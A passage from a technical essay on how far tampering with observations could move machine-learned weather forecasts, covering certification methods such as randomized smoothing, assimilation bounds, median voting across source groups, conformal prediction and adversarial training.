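Even with a physics-based model as the reference, a proof would have to analyze both models together. In the toy example, separate limits of 0.5 °C for the model and 0.8 °C for the true temperature prove only that the gap is at most 1.3 °C, twice its real size, because they do not account for both responding to moisture in the same direction.

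A partial comparison is already possible with physics-based models that have an adjoint, a companion program that computes the gradient of a chosen output with respect to the whole starting state. A centre could compare this gradient with the learned model's. *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models* (2025) describes such a study of the cyclone Xynthia, in which the learned model's gradients at 36 hours closely resembled those of a physics-based adjoint. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one storm, and a gradient describes only the response to very small changes.

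### A narrow interval around a failed forecast

An experiment by Hsiang and colleagues shows how little we can learn about the quality of a long forecast from a tight proof. They trained a small neural operator on the chaotic Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, fed its output back as input for 25 steps, and computed certified limits on the residual at each step. The starting state was fixed, so these are fixed-input certificates.

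The residual stayed below 10 for the first eight steps, then jumped to about 100,000 around steps 9 to 11 because the predicted field developed sharp features. The equation contains a fourth derivative, which is sensitive to such features. A ripple one tenth as long but equally high has a fourth derivative 10,000 times as large. The certified interval stayed narrow throughout, with a relative width below 15% in one measure and below 4% in the other, so the proof showed that the network's predictions no longer satisfied the equation.

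The jump is a failure of the network, not an effect of chaos, because an exact solution has zero residual at every step, however chaotic it is.

Chaos matters when the user wants to know how far the forecast is from the exact solution. Suppose that the initial error is at most δ, the residual is at most R, and no error can grow faster than at a rate γ. The error after time t is then at most

δe^(γt) + R(e^(γt) − 1)/γ.

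The first term is the growth of the initial error. The second adds up the errors the network makes along the way, which also grow. Both terms increase exponentially with time, and Hsiang and colleagues conclude that such limits are too loose to be informative for chaotic systems.

Some of that looseness comes from the method. The proof has to set γ to the fastest growth rate possible for any error pattern, but a real error does not always follow the fastest-growing pattern. If the worst-case rate were twice the typical one, thousandfold growth over ten days would become millionfold growth in the proof. The limits can be loose even without chaos. For the Burgers equation, the certified limit on the average error was 1.023, over 400 times the actual error of 0.0024.

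### Limits by lead time and by output

An error that doubles every day grows by only 19% over a single six-hour step. Chaos therefore does little to prevent a useful certificate for one step, and the bounds loosen exponentially over SFNO's eight layers because of the limits of bound propagation. Over two days the error grows fourfold, which still fits within a tolerance of about a degree if the analysis error is small, although a passing front can require a larger tolerance.

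An error of 0.01 °C in a growing pattern would reach 10 °C after ten days if it did not level off first. A faithful ten-day forecast of the temperature at one place therefore cannot have a useful certificate against ordinary analysis errors, whatever the method of proof. A certificate against much smaller tampering is still possible in principle. Beyond two or three weeks, a tight certificate for a single forecast would probably mean that the model had drifted towards the seasonal average.

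Rounding errors also start to matter at these lead times. Single-precision arithmetic is accurate to about one part in 17 million, so a rounding error that doubled 24 times would be as large as the value itself. Vonich and Hakim needed double precision to optimise forecasts over more than 14 days. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic would be unreliable for forecasts that long.

A regional average leaves more room for a tight certificate than a value at one point does. Differences between forecasts level off first at small scales, and in ECMWF's ensemble the differences in 400 km wind patterns had already levelled off at the start of the forecast. No faithful model could have a tight certificate for such details against ordinary analysis errors, even for the next day. Averaging over a region much wider than 400 km removes most of these details and leaves the large-scale error, which grows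 more slowly. Averaging helps less against an attacker, who can push the values across the whole region in the same direction.

For the probability of an event, by contrast, a certificate can promise the same limit at every lead time. Suppose an ensemble's starting states follow a normal distribution and an attacker shifts its centre by r standard deviations. The smoothing bound holds for any function of the starting state, including the real atmosphere's evolution over ten days, so the probability of any event can change by at most 2Φ(r/2) − 1. This is 4 percentage points for r = 0.1 and 38 for r = 1. Chaos does not loosen the limit, because it magnifies the ensemble's spread along with the shift. At very long lead times the true change is smaller than this limit, since the probability approaches its seasonal average whatever the starting state.

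Chaos is therefore no obstacle to certifying probabilities, but the number of input values still is. Even under the interpretation that makes the GenCast attack smaller, r is 7.9 for an ensemble whose independent noise is as strong as the background error. At that value, the bound allows almost any change in the probability.

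## What separates a certificate for the model from one for the operational forecast?

In April 2026 the weather station at Paris Charles de Gaulle airport twice recorded a suspicious jump in temperature. The readings decided bets on Polymarket, a prediction market, and both times the betting was more than double the usual amount, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). The French weather service inspected the station and filed a complaint about tampering. NPR (2026) reported that local meteorologists had ruled out a natural cause and that people on online forums suspected a lighter or a hairdryer, although the authorities were still investigating. Kuglitsch, Dramsch and colleagues say in *The risk of weather data sabotage is rising* (2026), an opinion piece for MIT Technology Review, that the winning bets were on 22 °C,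 on days that averaged about 18 °C.

Tampering of this kind alters an observation, whereas the certificates described so far cover changes to the analysis. Eos' *The AI Revolution in Weather Forecasting Is Here* divides the production of a forecast into five steps, and running the model is only one of them. A certificate for the operational forecast has to cover every step from the observations to the published forecast.

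### How far one observation moves the analysis

Let x_b be the background's temperature for a place and y a thermometer reading there. If the background error has standard deviation σ_b and the reading's error has standard deviation σ_o, the best linear estimate is

x_b + k(y − x_b), where k = σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_o²).

If both standard deviations are 1 K, k is 0.5, and altering the reading by 0.2 K moves the analysis by 0.1 K. With ten independent readings of the same quality, the background counts as an eleventh source, so each reading has a weight of 1/11. Altering one of them by 0.2 K then moves the analysis by 0.018 K, and altering all ten by that amount moves it by 0.18 K.

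An attacker therefore gains most where observations are scarce. Germany has more stations that meet the basic international standard than all of Africa, according to Down To Earth's *The sky we stopped watching* (2026), and only about one in ten of Africa's required surface stations meets the reporting needs of global models. Satellites cover both regions, but a false thermometer reading has fewer other readings to outweigh it in Chad than in Bavaria.

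### From one temperature to the whole map

For a whole map, the same estimate becomes

x_a = x_b + K(y − Hx_b), where K = BHᵀ(HBHᵀ + R)⁻¹.

Here x_a is the analysis, and y now stands for all the observations. H converts a state of the atmosphere into the observations it would produce, such as the radiation a satellite would measure. B is the covariance matrix of the background error, as before, and R is the corresponding matrix for the observation errors. K, the gain matrix, has one column per observation, which lists how far each value in the analysis moves when that observation changes by one unit. Because B links neighbouring values, changing one observation shifts the analysis smoothly across a whole region.

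If the observations change by v, the analysis changes by d = Kv. If a certificate covers the model for every d in the perturbation set D, a centre can extend it to the observations by showing that Kv is in D for every v an attacker might choose.

For certificates based on noise with the same correlations as the background error, this is easy, because

√(dᵀB⁻¹d) ≤ ½√(vᵀR⁻¹v).

The left side is the size of the change in the analysis, measured in background errors, and the right side is half the size of the change in the observations, measured in observation errors. The inequality follows from using coordinates in which the assimilation splits into separate problems with one observation each. If the background error in one of them is q times the observation error, changing the observation by one unit of its error moves the analysis by q/(1 + q²) units of background error, which is at most ½.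 A poor observation moves the analysis little because it gets little weight. A very good one gets nearly full weight, but one unit of its error is small compared with the background error.

If the noise is as strong as the background error, an event with a probability of 0.999 has a certified radius of 3.09. By the inequality, this covers any change to the observations of size up to 6.18. For a satellite that supplies 100,000 readings with independent errors, it would cover a change in every reading of just under 2% of the observation error. Changing every reading by 10% of the observation error gives a change of size 32, far above the limit of 6.18.

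A set defined by observations can also be much smaller than one defined on the grid. Imgrund and colleagues let the attacker change every value in the analysis, but an attacker who controls one satellite can change the analysis only by combinations of that satellite's columns in K. Such an attacker may be unable to make some of the changes that created false storms in GenCast.

### Where the linear formula fails

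Real assimilation follows this formula only approximately, partly because of quality control. Suppose a centre rejects any reading that differs from the background by more than three standard deviations of the expected difference. If the reading and the background each have an error standard deviation of 1 K, the limit is 4.24 K, so one accepted reading can move the analysis by at most 2.1 K. This rule usefully limits the influence of a reading, but it also creates a sudden jump. If a warm front arrives early, a genuine reading might be 4.2 K above the background and raise the analysis by 2.1 K. If an attacker then adds 0.1 K, the centre rejects the reading and the analysis falls back to the background, whereas the linear formula predicts a change of only 0.05 K. No finite Lipschitz constant can bound such a jump. Centres can instead reduce the weight of suspicious readings gradually, which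 removes the jump, but the gain K still depends on the data.

H is also nonlinear for many satellites, because the radiation they measure depends on temperature, moisture and cloud together. To compute the analysis, large centres therefore replace H with a linear approximation around the current estimate, solve the linear problem, and repeat from the new estimate a fixed number of times. A bound would have to pass through every round as if it were another set of layers in the network, and a small change in the observations might lead the iterations to a different solution.

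Errors in readings from the same satellite are often correlated, which changes the attacker's best choice. Suppose a satellite measures two neighbouring temperatures. The background errors are independent, the observation errors have a correlation of 0.9, and all have a standard deviation of 1 K. The difference between the two readings is much more reliable than their average, so the assimilation gives it more weight. Raising both readings by 0.2 K moves each temperature in the analysis by 0.07 K, while raising one and lowering the other by 0.2 K moves each by 0.18 K.

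The effect of tampering also persists, because each analysis is the starting point for the next background. Suppose an attacker raises the single thermometer reading by 0.2 K in every 12-hour cycle, and errors double in a day, as they eventually do in GraphCast. The analysis shifts by 0.10 K after one cycle, 0.17 K after two and 0.22 K after three. The shift levels off at 0.34 K, which is more than the attacker adds to each reading. If there are ten readings and the attacker alters one, the shift levels off at 0.021 K.

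Centres also estimate each satellite's systematic error from past data and subtract it. This correction may gradually cancel a constant false offset, but a patient attacker could use false readings to distort the correction itself. A certificate for only the latest set of observations does not cover this earlier tampering.

### Adding the noise to the observations

Randomized smoothing can avoid these complications because its bound holds for any function of the noisy input. A centre could treat the whole chain, from quality control to the final forecast, as the base model and add independent noise to the observations. Some centres, including ECMWF, already run ensembles of assimilations in which each member uses its own randomly perturbed observations.

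If the noise is as large as the observation error and 50 forecasts made this way all agree that Easton will stay below 30 °C, the certified radius is 1.57 observation errors. That radius would cover a change of up to 1.57 K to one thermometer with an error of 1 K, or a change of 0.5% of the observation error in each of 100,000 satellite readings. Covering a reading that is wrong by 4 K, roughly the difference in the Paris case, would require about 100,000 forecasts that all agree. If tampering lasts for several cycles, the changes in every cycle count towards the radius.

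The main drawback is computing time, because each run needs its own assimilation, which normally takes far more computing than a learned forecast. The forecasts must also start from the perturbed analyses themselves.

### Forecasts made directly from observations

Some newer systems have no separate assimilation step. Aardvark Weather, from the University of Cambridge, and GraphDOP, from ECMWF, are networks that turn observations into a forecast. Turner (2025), one of Aardvark's developers, argues in *AI can democratise weather forecasting* that AI can bring good forecasts to countries without high-quality data or large computers. Down To Earth describes a Cambridge system that runs on a desktop computer and beats the US national model on many variables with a tenth of the input.

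With the whole chain in one network, a single backward pass computes how strongly each thermometer, balloon or satellite reading affects tomorrow's forecast for Easton. This gives the linear response to all the observations at once, which is useful for proving a limit on how much the forecast can change, but an attacker who has the weights can also use it to choose which readings to alter. Against a conventional system, the attacker would first have to predict how the assimilation will use the altered readings, which requires a copy of the centre's software or a good imitation of it.

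Smoothing may also work better for networks trained on raw observations. Real observations already contain errors, so adding independent noise of the same size increases their total error by only 41%. Such a network might tolerate this noise more easily than GenCast would tolerate noise at every grid point of a smooth analysis. It would also need no new assimilation for each noisy run.

But Kuglitsch and colleagues describe assimilation as a quality filter that forecasts from raw observations would skip. A network can learn to discount implausible readings, but someone would have to test how well it does so when an attacker chooses the false readings to deceive it. A network that uses only the last few hours of observations and no background has a compensating advantage, because false readings drop out of its input once those hours have passed.

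### Compromised satellites and broken sensors

A limit on the L2 norm poorly describes an attack through one compromised satellite. The attacker can change that satellite's readings by any amount that passes quality control but cannot change any other readings. A norm limit wide enough to allow large changes to the compromised satellite's readings also allows large changes to those of every other instrument, which makes the proof much harder than this threat requires.

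Cullen and colleagues warn that the usual norm-based sets are unlikely to cover a rotated or shifted image. The equivalent in weather data is satellite readings with the wrong position or time. Shifting an image by 50 km hardly changes the values in a calm region but changes them drastically at the edge of a storm.

Ordinary sensor faults have their own patterns. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) simulated eight types of fault. Some readings drifted by up to 0.75 standard deviations or spiked by up to 7.5, some sensors stuck at their last value, and gaps covered up to half of the input history. They tested networks that forecast air quality, wind power, the state of an electricity transformer and road traffic.

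The networks that were most accurate on clean data were not always the most accurate under the worst fault. Training with adversarial or random changes helped most where false values did the most damage. For road traffic, where missing data mattered more, training on other simulated faults worked better. Windmann and colleagues chose the severity levels to allow comparison and did not estimate them from real faults. They tested the networks but did not prove any guarantees. For weather, the results suggest that a certificate against small changes in value could leave out the faults that matter most.

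Several of these faults are easier to certify against than an arbitrary attack. A centre that uses 100 satellites can run the forecast 100 times, leaving out a different satellite each time, to measure exactly how far any single outage can move it. Covering every pair of outages takes another 4,950 runs. If one satellite's readings all drift by the same unknown amount, the perturbation set has only one dimension. Dividing that set into small pieces and bounding the forecast over each is far more practical than it would be if 10 million values could change separately.

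Extreme weather can also cause several faults at once, which a certificate for single outages would not cover. In August 2026, a flood in Nepal's Trishuli valley destroyed four monitoring stations, Down To Earth reports.

### Nine forecasts from separate sources

A different design protects against a compromised satellite, however large its false readings are. This scheme is an original illustration, but similar ones exist for tampered training data, in which developers split the data into separate parts, train a network on each and take a vote.

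A centre divides its sources into nine groups with no source in common, makes a forecast from each group, and publishes the median. Suppose the forecasts for Easton, in order, are

28.1, 28.6, 28.9, 29.2, **29.4**, 29.7, 30.1, 30.4 and 31.1 °C.

If an attacker controls one group, only one of the nine values can change, so the median stays between the fourth and sixth of the original values, 29.2 and 29.7 °C. If the attacker controls two groups, the median stays between the third and seventh, 28.9 and 30.1 °C, so a false warning at 30 °C becomes possible.

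This proof needs no noise and no assumptions about the network, the assimilation or the attacker's skill. It also works in reverse. If one of the nine groups was already corrupted when the forecasts were made, the median without the tampering would lie between the fourth and sixth smallest of the values the centre has.

For a yes/no event, a majority vote can combine the groups' forecasts. If seven of the nine forecasts predict no heat warning, corrupting two groups leaves at least five votes for no warning. A vote can also cover a combination of events, whereas taking the median separately at each grid point could produce a map that matches none of the forecasts.

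The groups have to be independent in practice. Each needs its own assimilation cycle, because a shared background would carry false data from one group to all the others. Satellites controlled by the same operator belong in one group, as do identical instruments with the same design fault. The scheme offers no protection against tampering with the archive used to train the network, which could affect all nine forecasts.

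The drawback is that each forecast starts from a less accurate analysis. Suppose ninety readings with errors of 1 K measure the same temperature, and the background error is also 1 K. An analysis that uses all ninety has an error of 0.10 K, while one that uses only ten has an error of 0.30 K. If errors double every day, each forecast loses about a day and a half of useful lead time. The median recovers most of that loss if the nine errors are independent and normally distributed. Its error is about 0.12 K, so it loses only about five hours.

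That estimate is optimistic because real sources are not interchangeable. Microwave instruments, for example, can measure through most cloud, and a group without them may give a poor analysis of a storm. Every group's background would also be worse after many cycles with fewer observations. The Cambridge system beat the US model on many variables with a tenth of the usual input, which is mildly encouraging because each of nine groups would have about that share. But its developers could draw that tenth from many kinds of instrument, and the best forecasts available are better than the US model's.

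The guarantee is also looser when the nine forecasts disagree more. Near a front, or after ten days, the fourth and sixth values could be several degrees apart.

### Deadlines, new versions and rounding errors

A certificate holds for one set of observations, so a centre needs a new one for every forecast. Kuglitsch and colleagues note that careful checks of weather data take hours or days, while forecasts have to go out on schedule. Hsiang and colleagues needed more than three and a half hours for one temperature limit with a fixed input. Nine separate forecasts, or thousands of noisy ones, can run at the same time if the centre has enough computers. The centre could also publish the forecast on time and add the certificate later, which might still help an official who has until the evening to decide on a warning for two days ahead.

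Retraining changes the network's weights and voids any proof that depends on them, such as a bound on its Lipschitz constant. A certificate that the centre computes for each forecast applies to whichever version made that forecast. However, after every update the centre would need to retest how tight these certificates usually are and how accurate the smoothed model is. Upgrading the assimilation system also matters, because it changes K and the kind of analysis the network receives.

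Processing after the model runs can also loosen a limit. Many centres correct the model's output statistically for local conditions. If the correction for Easton multiplies the model's temperature by 1.2 and subtracts a constant, a limit of 0.5 °C on the model becomes 0.6 °C on the published forecast.

*Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2023) shows that rounding can make a smoothing certificate false. When a computer adds noise to a number, it rounds the sum to the nearest value it can store. Some stored values cannot be reached from a given starting number, so the last digits of the noisy input contain information about the original number.

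The paper's simplest example has one input. The base model subtracts 210/255 from the noisy input, adds it back, and answers yes if the result exactly equals the noisy input. With noise of 0.5 and 100,000 runs, it answered yes practically every time when the original input was 210/255, which gave a certified radius of 1.26. When the original input was zero, which is 0.82 away, it answered yes in 46% of runs. The smoothed answer there was therefore no, although the certificate guaranteed a yes everywhere within the radius.

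The traces add up across the many values in an input. Voráček and Hein deliberately built an image classifier with false certificates. Its images had 3,072 values each, and it had a certified radius of 3 on all 1,000 test images, although each image had an altered version within a distance of 1 that changed the label. For the ordinary image classifiers they tested, a corrected procedure gave very similar certificates to the usual one, though they caution that this proves nothing about other models. GenCast's input has over 3,000 times as many values as those images, so traces too faint to matter individually could matter more in total.

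The corrected procedure adds almost no computing time when the input has a limited number of levels, as pixels do. A centre could approximate this by rounding each field to fixed steps, such as 0.01 K for temperature, before adding noise. Rounding errors also affect other methods of proof, and some have produced false certificates, but Voráček and Hein explain that including these errors in the bounds can make the methods sound. The errors are about 10⁻⁸ in single precision and 10⁻⁴ in half precision, so a proof for a single-precision network does not automatically cover a faster half-precision version.

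Finally, a centre has to choose a tolerance, and no single limit would suit all its users.

### What forecasting institutions and regulators ask for

Public discussion of learned forecasts has focused on skill and data security. In a Nature comment, *Can AI models reliably forecast extreme weather events?*, Nath and Palmer (2026) call for more rigorous testing before public forecasting agencies widely adopt AI. *Forecasting the Future*, from the World Meteorological Organization, the United Nations agency for weather, describes two pilot projects whose aims do not require a proof of stability. One compares AI forecasts for the next few hours and investigates their operational value. The other aims to deliver detailed learned forecasts from the global to the local scale.

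ECMWF's *Unlocking the black box* describes the difficulty of seeing how AI models work as a significant barrier to adoption for some users. An explanation of which inputs influenced a forecast could help a forecaster notice something odd, but it does not bound how much the forecast would change if the input were different.

Kuglitsch and colleagues come closest to the subject. One of the four, Jesper Dramsch, works on AIFS at ECMWF, but the piece is opinion, not ECMWF policy. The threats they describe range from a gambler with a hairdryer, through traders who bias renewable energy forecasts to move electricity prices, to a state that triggers or silences a disaster warning. They consider the risks manageable for now. They argue that existing checks can usually catch tampering with one station but struggle when someone makes small, plausible changes at many stations at once.

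They recommend continuous monitoring of stations with human oversight, tools for explainability and adversarial robustness throughout the AI system, and clear accountability from station operators to the people who act on a forecast. They do not ask for certificates. The Paris case gives some support to their emphasis on people, since members of a French climate association noticed the false readings by chance.

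Regulators could eventually create demand for proofs. In 2023, when the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal, Voráček and Hein expected that authorities would evaluate certified robustness in safety-critical systems. The Act as adopted requires high-risk systems to be appropriately robust, including against adversarial inputs where relevant, but does not require certificates as evidence. Its list of high-risk uses omits weather forecasting but includes safety components in the electricity supply. Voráček and Hein also warned that a dishonest company could exploit rounding to obtain false certificates on test cases it knew in advance, much as carmakers programmed diesel engines to recognise an emissions test. An authority that accepted certificates would therefore have to inspect the code that produced them and choose the test cases itself.

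## Which weaker assurances are available today?

A weather centre that cannot prove how far tampering could move its forecast can still offer users weaker assurances. The best developed of these is conformal prediction, which uses past forecast errors to calculate an interval that contains the real weather at a stated rate, such as 90% of the time.

### An interval from 99 past errors

Suppose a centre has 99 past two-day temperature forecasts for Easton, none of them from the model's training data, and the temperature observed for each. It computes the absolute error of each forecast and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For 90% coverage, it takes the 90th error. If that error is 2.1 °C and today's forecast is 29.4 °C, the centre publishes an interval from 27.3 to 31.5 °C.

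Today's error will be the hundredth in the record. If today's case is comparable with the past ones (statisticians call such cases exchangeable), its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list, so it has a 90% chance of being among the smallest 90. In that case, it is no larger than the 90th past error, and the interval contains the temperature. For n past errors and a permitted miss rate of α, the centre takes the error with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

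The proof needs no assumptions about the network or the distribution of its errors, and a poor model gets a wide interval. A 90% interval needs at least 9 past errors, and a 99% interval at least 99. The 90% coverage is an average over all the records of past errors the centre might have collected. For an interval built from one particular record of 99 errors, the true coverage is typically within about 3 percentage points of 90%.

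### Coverage on real weather models

*Valid Error Bars for Neural Weather Models using Conformal Prediction* (Gopakumar, Oskarrson and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Hi-LAM, a network that forecasts 17 variables over the Nordic region up to 57 hours ahead. It computed a separate interval for every variable, grid point and lead time from forecast errors in September 2021, then tested the intervals on September 2022. For a version of Hi-LAM that outputs a single forecast, intervals with a 90% target contained 91.09% of the reference values. A second version also outputs a standard deviation, and its intervals contained only 74.62% of the values before conformal prediction and 91.08% after. The reference values came from a physics-based forecasting system, so these figures do not show how often the intervals contained the observed weather.

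Intervals of fixed width can be wider than necessary. Solar radiation is easy to forecast at night, but a 33-hour forecast can fall at night or during the day, depending on when it starts, so the single-forecast version had wide intervals for solar radiation even at night. Scaling the intervals by the network's own standard deviation made these narrow at night and reduced the average width over all variables by about 15%.

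The assumption that past and present cases are comparable may not hold for weather, because forecast errors vary with the season and change when a centre upgrades its model or loses a satellite. Gopakumar and colleagues used the same month in both years to limit this problem. If Easton's errors are normally distributed and become 50% larger in a stormy season, the interval of 2.1 °C either side of the forecast contains the temperature only 73% of the time.

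Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, dealt with this by correcting the interval continually. They started with the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of an ensemble and added a padding c at both ends. In the simplest form of the method, every miss raises c by 0.9η and every success lowers it by 0.1η, where η is a step size, so one miss balances nine successes. Over T forecasts, the share of misses is exactly

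0.1 + (final c − initial c)/(ηT).

If the padding has changed by 2 °C after 400 forecasts with a step size of 0.5 °C, the share of misses is within one percentage point of 10%. Over time, the share approaches 10% as long as the padding stays within fixed limits, which it does for any variable that also has fixed limits.

Asch and colleagues tested a version of this on GenCast, AIFS ENS and NeuralGCM, using temperature and 12-hour precipitation from 2022 to 2024. The original ensembles were usually too narrow, even though GenCast does well on the common test that compares spread with error. After the correction, average coverage matched the target almost exactly at lead times from 1 to 15 days. It typically took days to get within one percentage point of the target and about a month to get within a tenth of a point. A standard score for the whole forecast distribution hardly changed, so the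 correction did not reach the target by making the intervals needlessly wide.

The guarantee does not extend to extreme weather. If one day in 20 were a heat-wave day, the intervals could miss the true value on all of those days and still reach 90% coverage overall, as long as they contained it on 94.7% of the other days. On days above the 95th percentile for the place and date, the original ensembles had worse coverage than usual. The correction improved coverage of extreme temperatures but did not reach the target, and it helped only slightly with extreme precipitation. It also treats each grid point separately, so it gives no probability that a whole map is right.

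### Why average coverage does not stop an attacker

The interval's width is based on past errors from unaltered inputs, so an attack on today's input does not widen it. If someone raised every Easton forecast by 0.5 °C, the most that a change within the disc of radius 0.1 can achieve, coverage would fall from 90% to 87%, assuming normally distributed errors. An attacker who could correctly guess the sign of each error and push the forecast further from the truth would lower coverage to 79%. The attack on GenCast raised temperature forecasts by 24.6 °C on average, and an interval of 2.1 °C either side of such a forecast would almost never contain the real temperature.

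The formula for the continual correction is pure arithmetic, so it holds even under attack, but the attacker can choose which days the misses fall on. If an attack succeeds every tenth day, the padding grows until the interval almost never misses on the other nine, and overall coverage is still 90%. If attacks succeeded every day, the padding would grow until the intervals included both the false forecast and the truth. The correction also comes late, because the centre must wait five days to learn whether a five-day forecast missed. If someone tampers with the thermometer that supplies the outcome, the guarantee applies to the false readings rather than the true temperatures.

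### Wider intervals for changes of a stated size

Robust conformal prediction restores 90% coverage for every input change up to a stated size. Under Easton's certificate, no change in the disc moves the forecast by more than 0.5 °C, so the centre can widen the interval from 2.1 to 2.6 °C either side. If the forecast from the unaltered input is within 2.1 °C of the truth, the forecast from the altered input is within 2.6 °C.

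The method therefore depends on an input-perturbation certificate or an equivalent bound on the error. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that Gendler and colleagues based theirs on randomized smoothing. Their proof did not properly account for the limited number of noisy runs. A later correction made the method valid but so cautious that, in tests by Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues on images with ten possible labels, it returned all ten every time. Their paper, *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024), used bound propagation instead of randomized smoothing and extended the idea to regression.

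In the regression tests, small networks predicted the total score that simulated agents would collect over five time steps. The target coverage was again 90%. In the most vulnerable of three tasks, an attack that changed each input by up to 0.04 lowered the coverage of ordinary intervals to 74.5%. Applying bound propagation to the past cases raised coverage to 96.6% and made the intervals 64% longer. Applying it to each new input instead raised coverage to 98.5% and made them 74% longer. Applying it to past cases adds no computing time to a new forecast, which would suit a centre with deadlines, but the centre would have to recalibrate to protect against a different size of change.

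Jeary and colleagues say that for large networks the bounds would be too loose to be useful, which is also the obstacle for SFNO.

A centre may not want to publish wider intervals every day to guard against rare attacks. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) instead keeps the ordinary interval and bounds how far an attack can change its coverage. For Easton, the centre would count the errors below 1.6 °C and those below 2.6 °C in a further set of past cases. If errors are normally distributed, coverage under attack is between 79% and 96%. The centre could no longer promise 90% coverage under attack, and it would still need the certificate.

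In all these methods, coverage is still an average over comparable cases, so none of them guarantees that the interval for a particular storm contains the true value.

### Cheaper certificates that are sometimes wrong

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* proposes replacing most runs of a certificate that takes a lot of computation with a quick substitute, called a proxy certificate. The method applies to classifiers. The simplest proxy adds noise to the input once, runs the classifier, and approves the answer if the classifier's confidence exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the developers run the full certificate on 200 to 500 past inputs, which need no labels, and choose the lowest threshold that keeps false approvals rare enough.

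A false approval occurs when an allowed change has flipped the answer but the proxy approves it anyway. This is guaranteed to happen for at most 5% of future inputs on average. Ordinary randomized smoothing limits the risk of error separately for each input. The proxy's guarantee covers only the average, so its errors may concentrate in rare or unusual cases.

On ImageNet photographs, with a radius of 0.14, randomized smoothing certified 70.06% of inputs using 1,950 noisy runs each, while the proxy approved 56.11% using one run each. Both also needed 50 runs to choose the label, so the proxy reduced the total from 2,000 runs to 51. The gap in coverage was wider at a radius of 0.5, where smoothing certified 55% and the proxy approved 29%. The guarantee allows false approvals on up to 5% of all inputs, so when only 29% are approved, about one approval in six could be false. The measured rate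 was 0.26% of inputs. A developer can also run the full certificate only on the inputs the proxy rejects, which took 779 runs on average at the smaller radius.

The method could apply to a heat warning, which is a yes/no answer, using the forecast's distance from 30 °C to measure confidence. Running 3,000 noisy forecasts for each of 300 past analyses would take almost four days on the machine that produced the 7,424-member ensemble. After that, the daily computation would be small. But the proxy reduces the number of runs without reducing the noise they need, and the centre would have to recalibrate it when the weather or the model changed.

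### Training against attacks

Developers can also try to make the network less fragile. In adversarial training, they search for harmful input changes and train the network to respond correctly to them. In input denoising, they filter the input before it reaches the network. *Beyond Uniform Sampling* (Roy, Chakraborty and Alam, 2026) combines the two methods for a neural operator that solves the Burgers equation from a starting curve stored at 64 points.

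Their attack added a smooth bump to the starting curve and searched for the position and height that caused the largest error. The highest bumps were 30 to 60% as high as a typical curve's peak. Like Sun, they measured the error relative to a conventional solver's solution for the same altered curve. Every version could use 600 solver runs for training.

| Training | Error on unaltered inputs | Error under attack |
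|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.27% | 12.15% |
| Extra examples with random bumps | 3.97% | 4.53% |
| Denoising filter | 2.59% | 2.64% |
| Extra examples where attacks succeeded | 1.69% | 1.74% |
| Filter and attack-based examples | 1.21% | 0.83% |

The filter compresses the 64 values to 32, then rebuilds them, which removes some fine detail. Together, the two methods cut the error under attack by 93% and also improved ordinary accuracy.

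The last row also shows how weak such evidence is. The error was 0.83% under attack, compared with 1.21% on unaltered inputs. The worst attack on an input can never reduce the error, because the attacker could choose a bump of height zero. So either the attacked inputs were easier than the others or the search missed the worst bumps. The search also adjusted only two numbers, whereas a real attacker might change all 64 values separately. Roy and colleagues call their results preliminary.

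Success against one attack can hide a new weakness. The toy model forecasts 29.4 + 3a − 4b °C for Easton. Suppose a developer trains it only against changes in *a*, and its forecast becomes 29.4 − 6b °C. Repeating the attack on *a* now has no effect, but the worst change in the disc moves the forecast by 0.6 °C, up from 0.5 °C. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* notes that stronger attacks have broken many defences that had only experimental support.

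Huang and colleagues trained StablePDENet against a broader range of input changes. For some equations each input value could change separately, while for others the changes had to be combinations of smooth waves. They report that StablePDENet is more accurate than a standard network on attacked inputs and competitive on unaltered ones. Imgrund and colleagues think adversarial training would probably cost too much for a leading weather model or make its forecasts worse. They recommend that developers at least test new models against attacks like theirs, which could force an attacker to make larger, more detectable changes.

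### The chance that an ordinary error changes the answer

Many users worry less about attackers than about faulty instruments. For them, *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (Scher and Trügler, 2022) proposes estimating the probability that a realistic input error would change a particular prediction. The user describes the likely errors for that case, samples many of them at random, and counts how often the classifier's answer changes. The paper applies this to a classifier that predicts fog at an airport, among other cases.

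Suppose a classifier predicts fog whenever the humidity is above 97%, and the reading is 96%. If the sensor's error has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, 31% of realistic errors change the prediction to fog. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points, only 2.3% do. The smallest change that flips the prediction is one point in both cases, so a certified radius would be the same for both sensors. Scher and Trügler use this kind of difference to argue that distance to the nearest harmful change is a poor measure of robustness to natural errors.

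They consider the method suitable only for classifiers with few inputs, because it relies on random sampling. But with 10,000 draws, a user can estimate a probability of 3% to within about 0.2 percentage points for any number of inputs. The main obstacle is describing realistic errors in 10 million related values, which weather centres already attempt when they start ensembles from perturbed analyses. Like other random tests, the method provides little information about deliberate changes.

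### A second model or fewer sources

A centre could check every forecast of extreme weather against a physics-based model. This would use the slower model only when it mattered most, but Imgrund and colleagues point out that the check fails when an attack hides an event. When they hid Cyclone Amphan's rain, for example, nothing in the forecast for that area would have triggered the check.

Running both models every time closes that gap, but someone must still decide which model is right when they disagree. Learned models sometimes predict extremes earlier and more accurately, so a disagreement doesn't necessarily mean there was an attack. Suppose the models disagree on one in five forecasts of extreme weather for ordinary reasons, and one such forecast in 1,000 results from an attack. Then only about one disagreement in 200 would come from an attack.

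The centre also needs a rule for what to do when the models disagree. If it warns whenever either model predicts a storm, an attacker has to change both forecasts to hide a storm but only one to cause a false alarm. If it warns only when both predict one, false alarms are harder to cause, but real storms are easier to hide. Both models may also start from the same altered analysis, in which case the check helps only if the physics-based model responds less to the alteration than the machine-learned one does.

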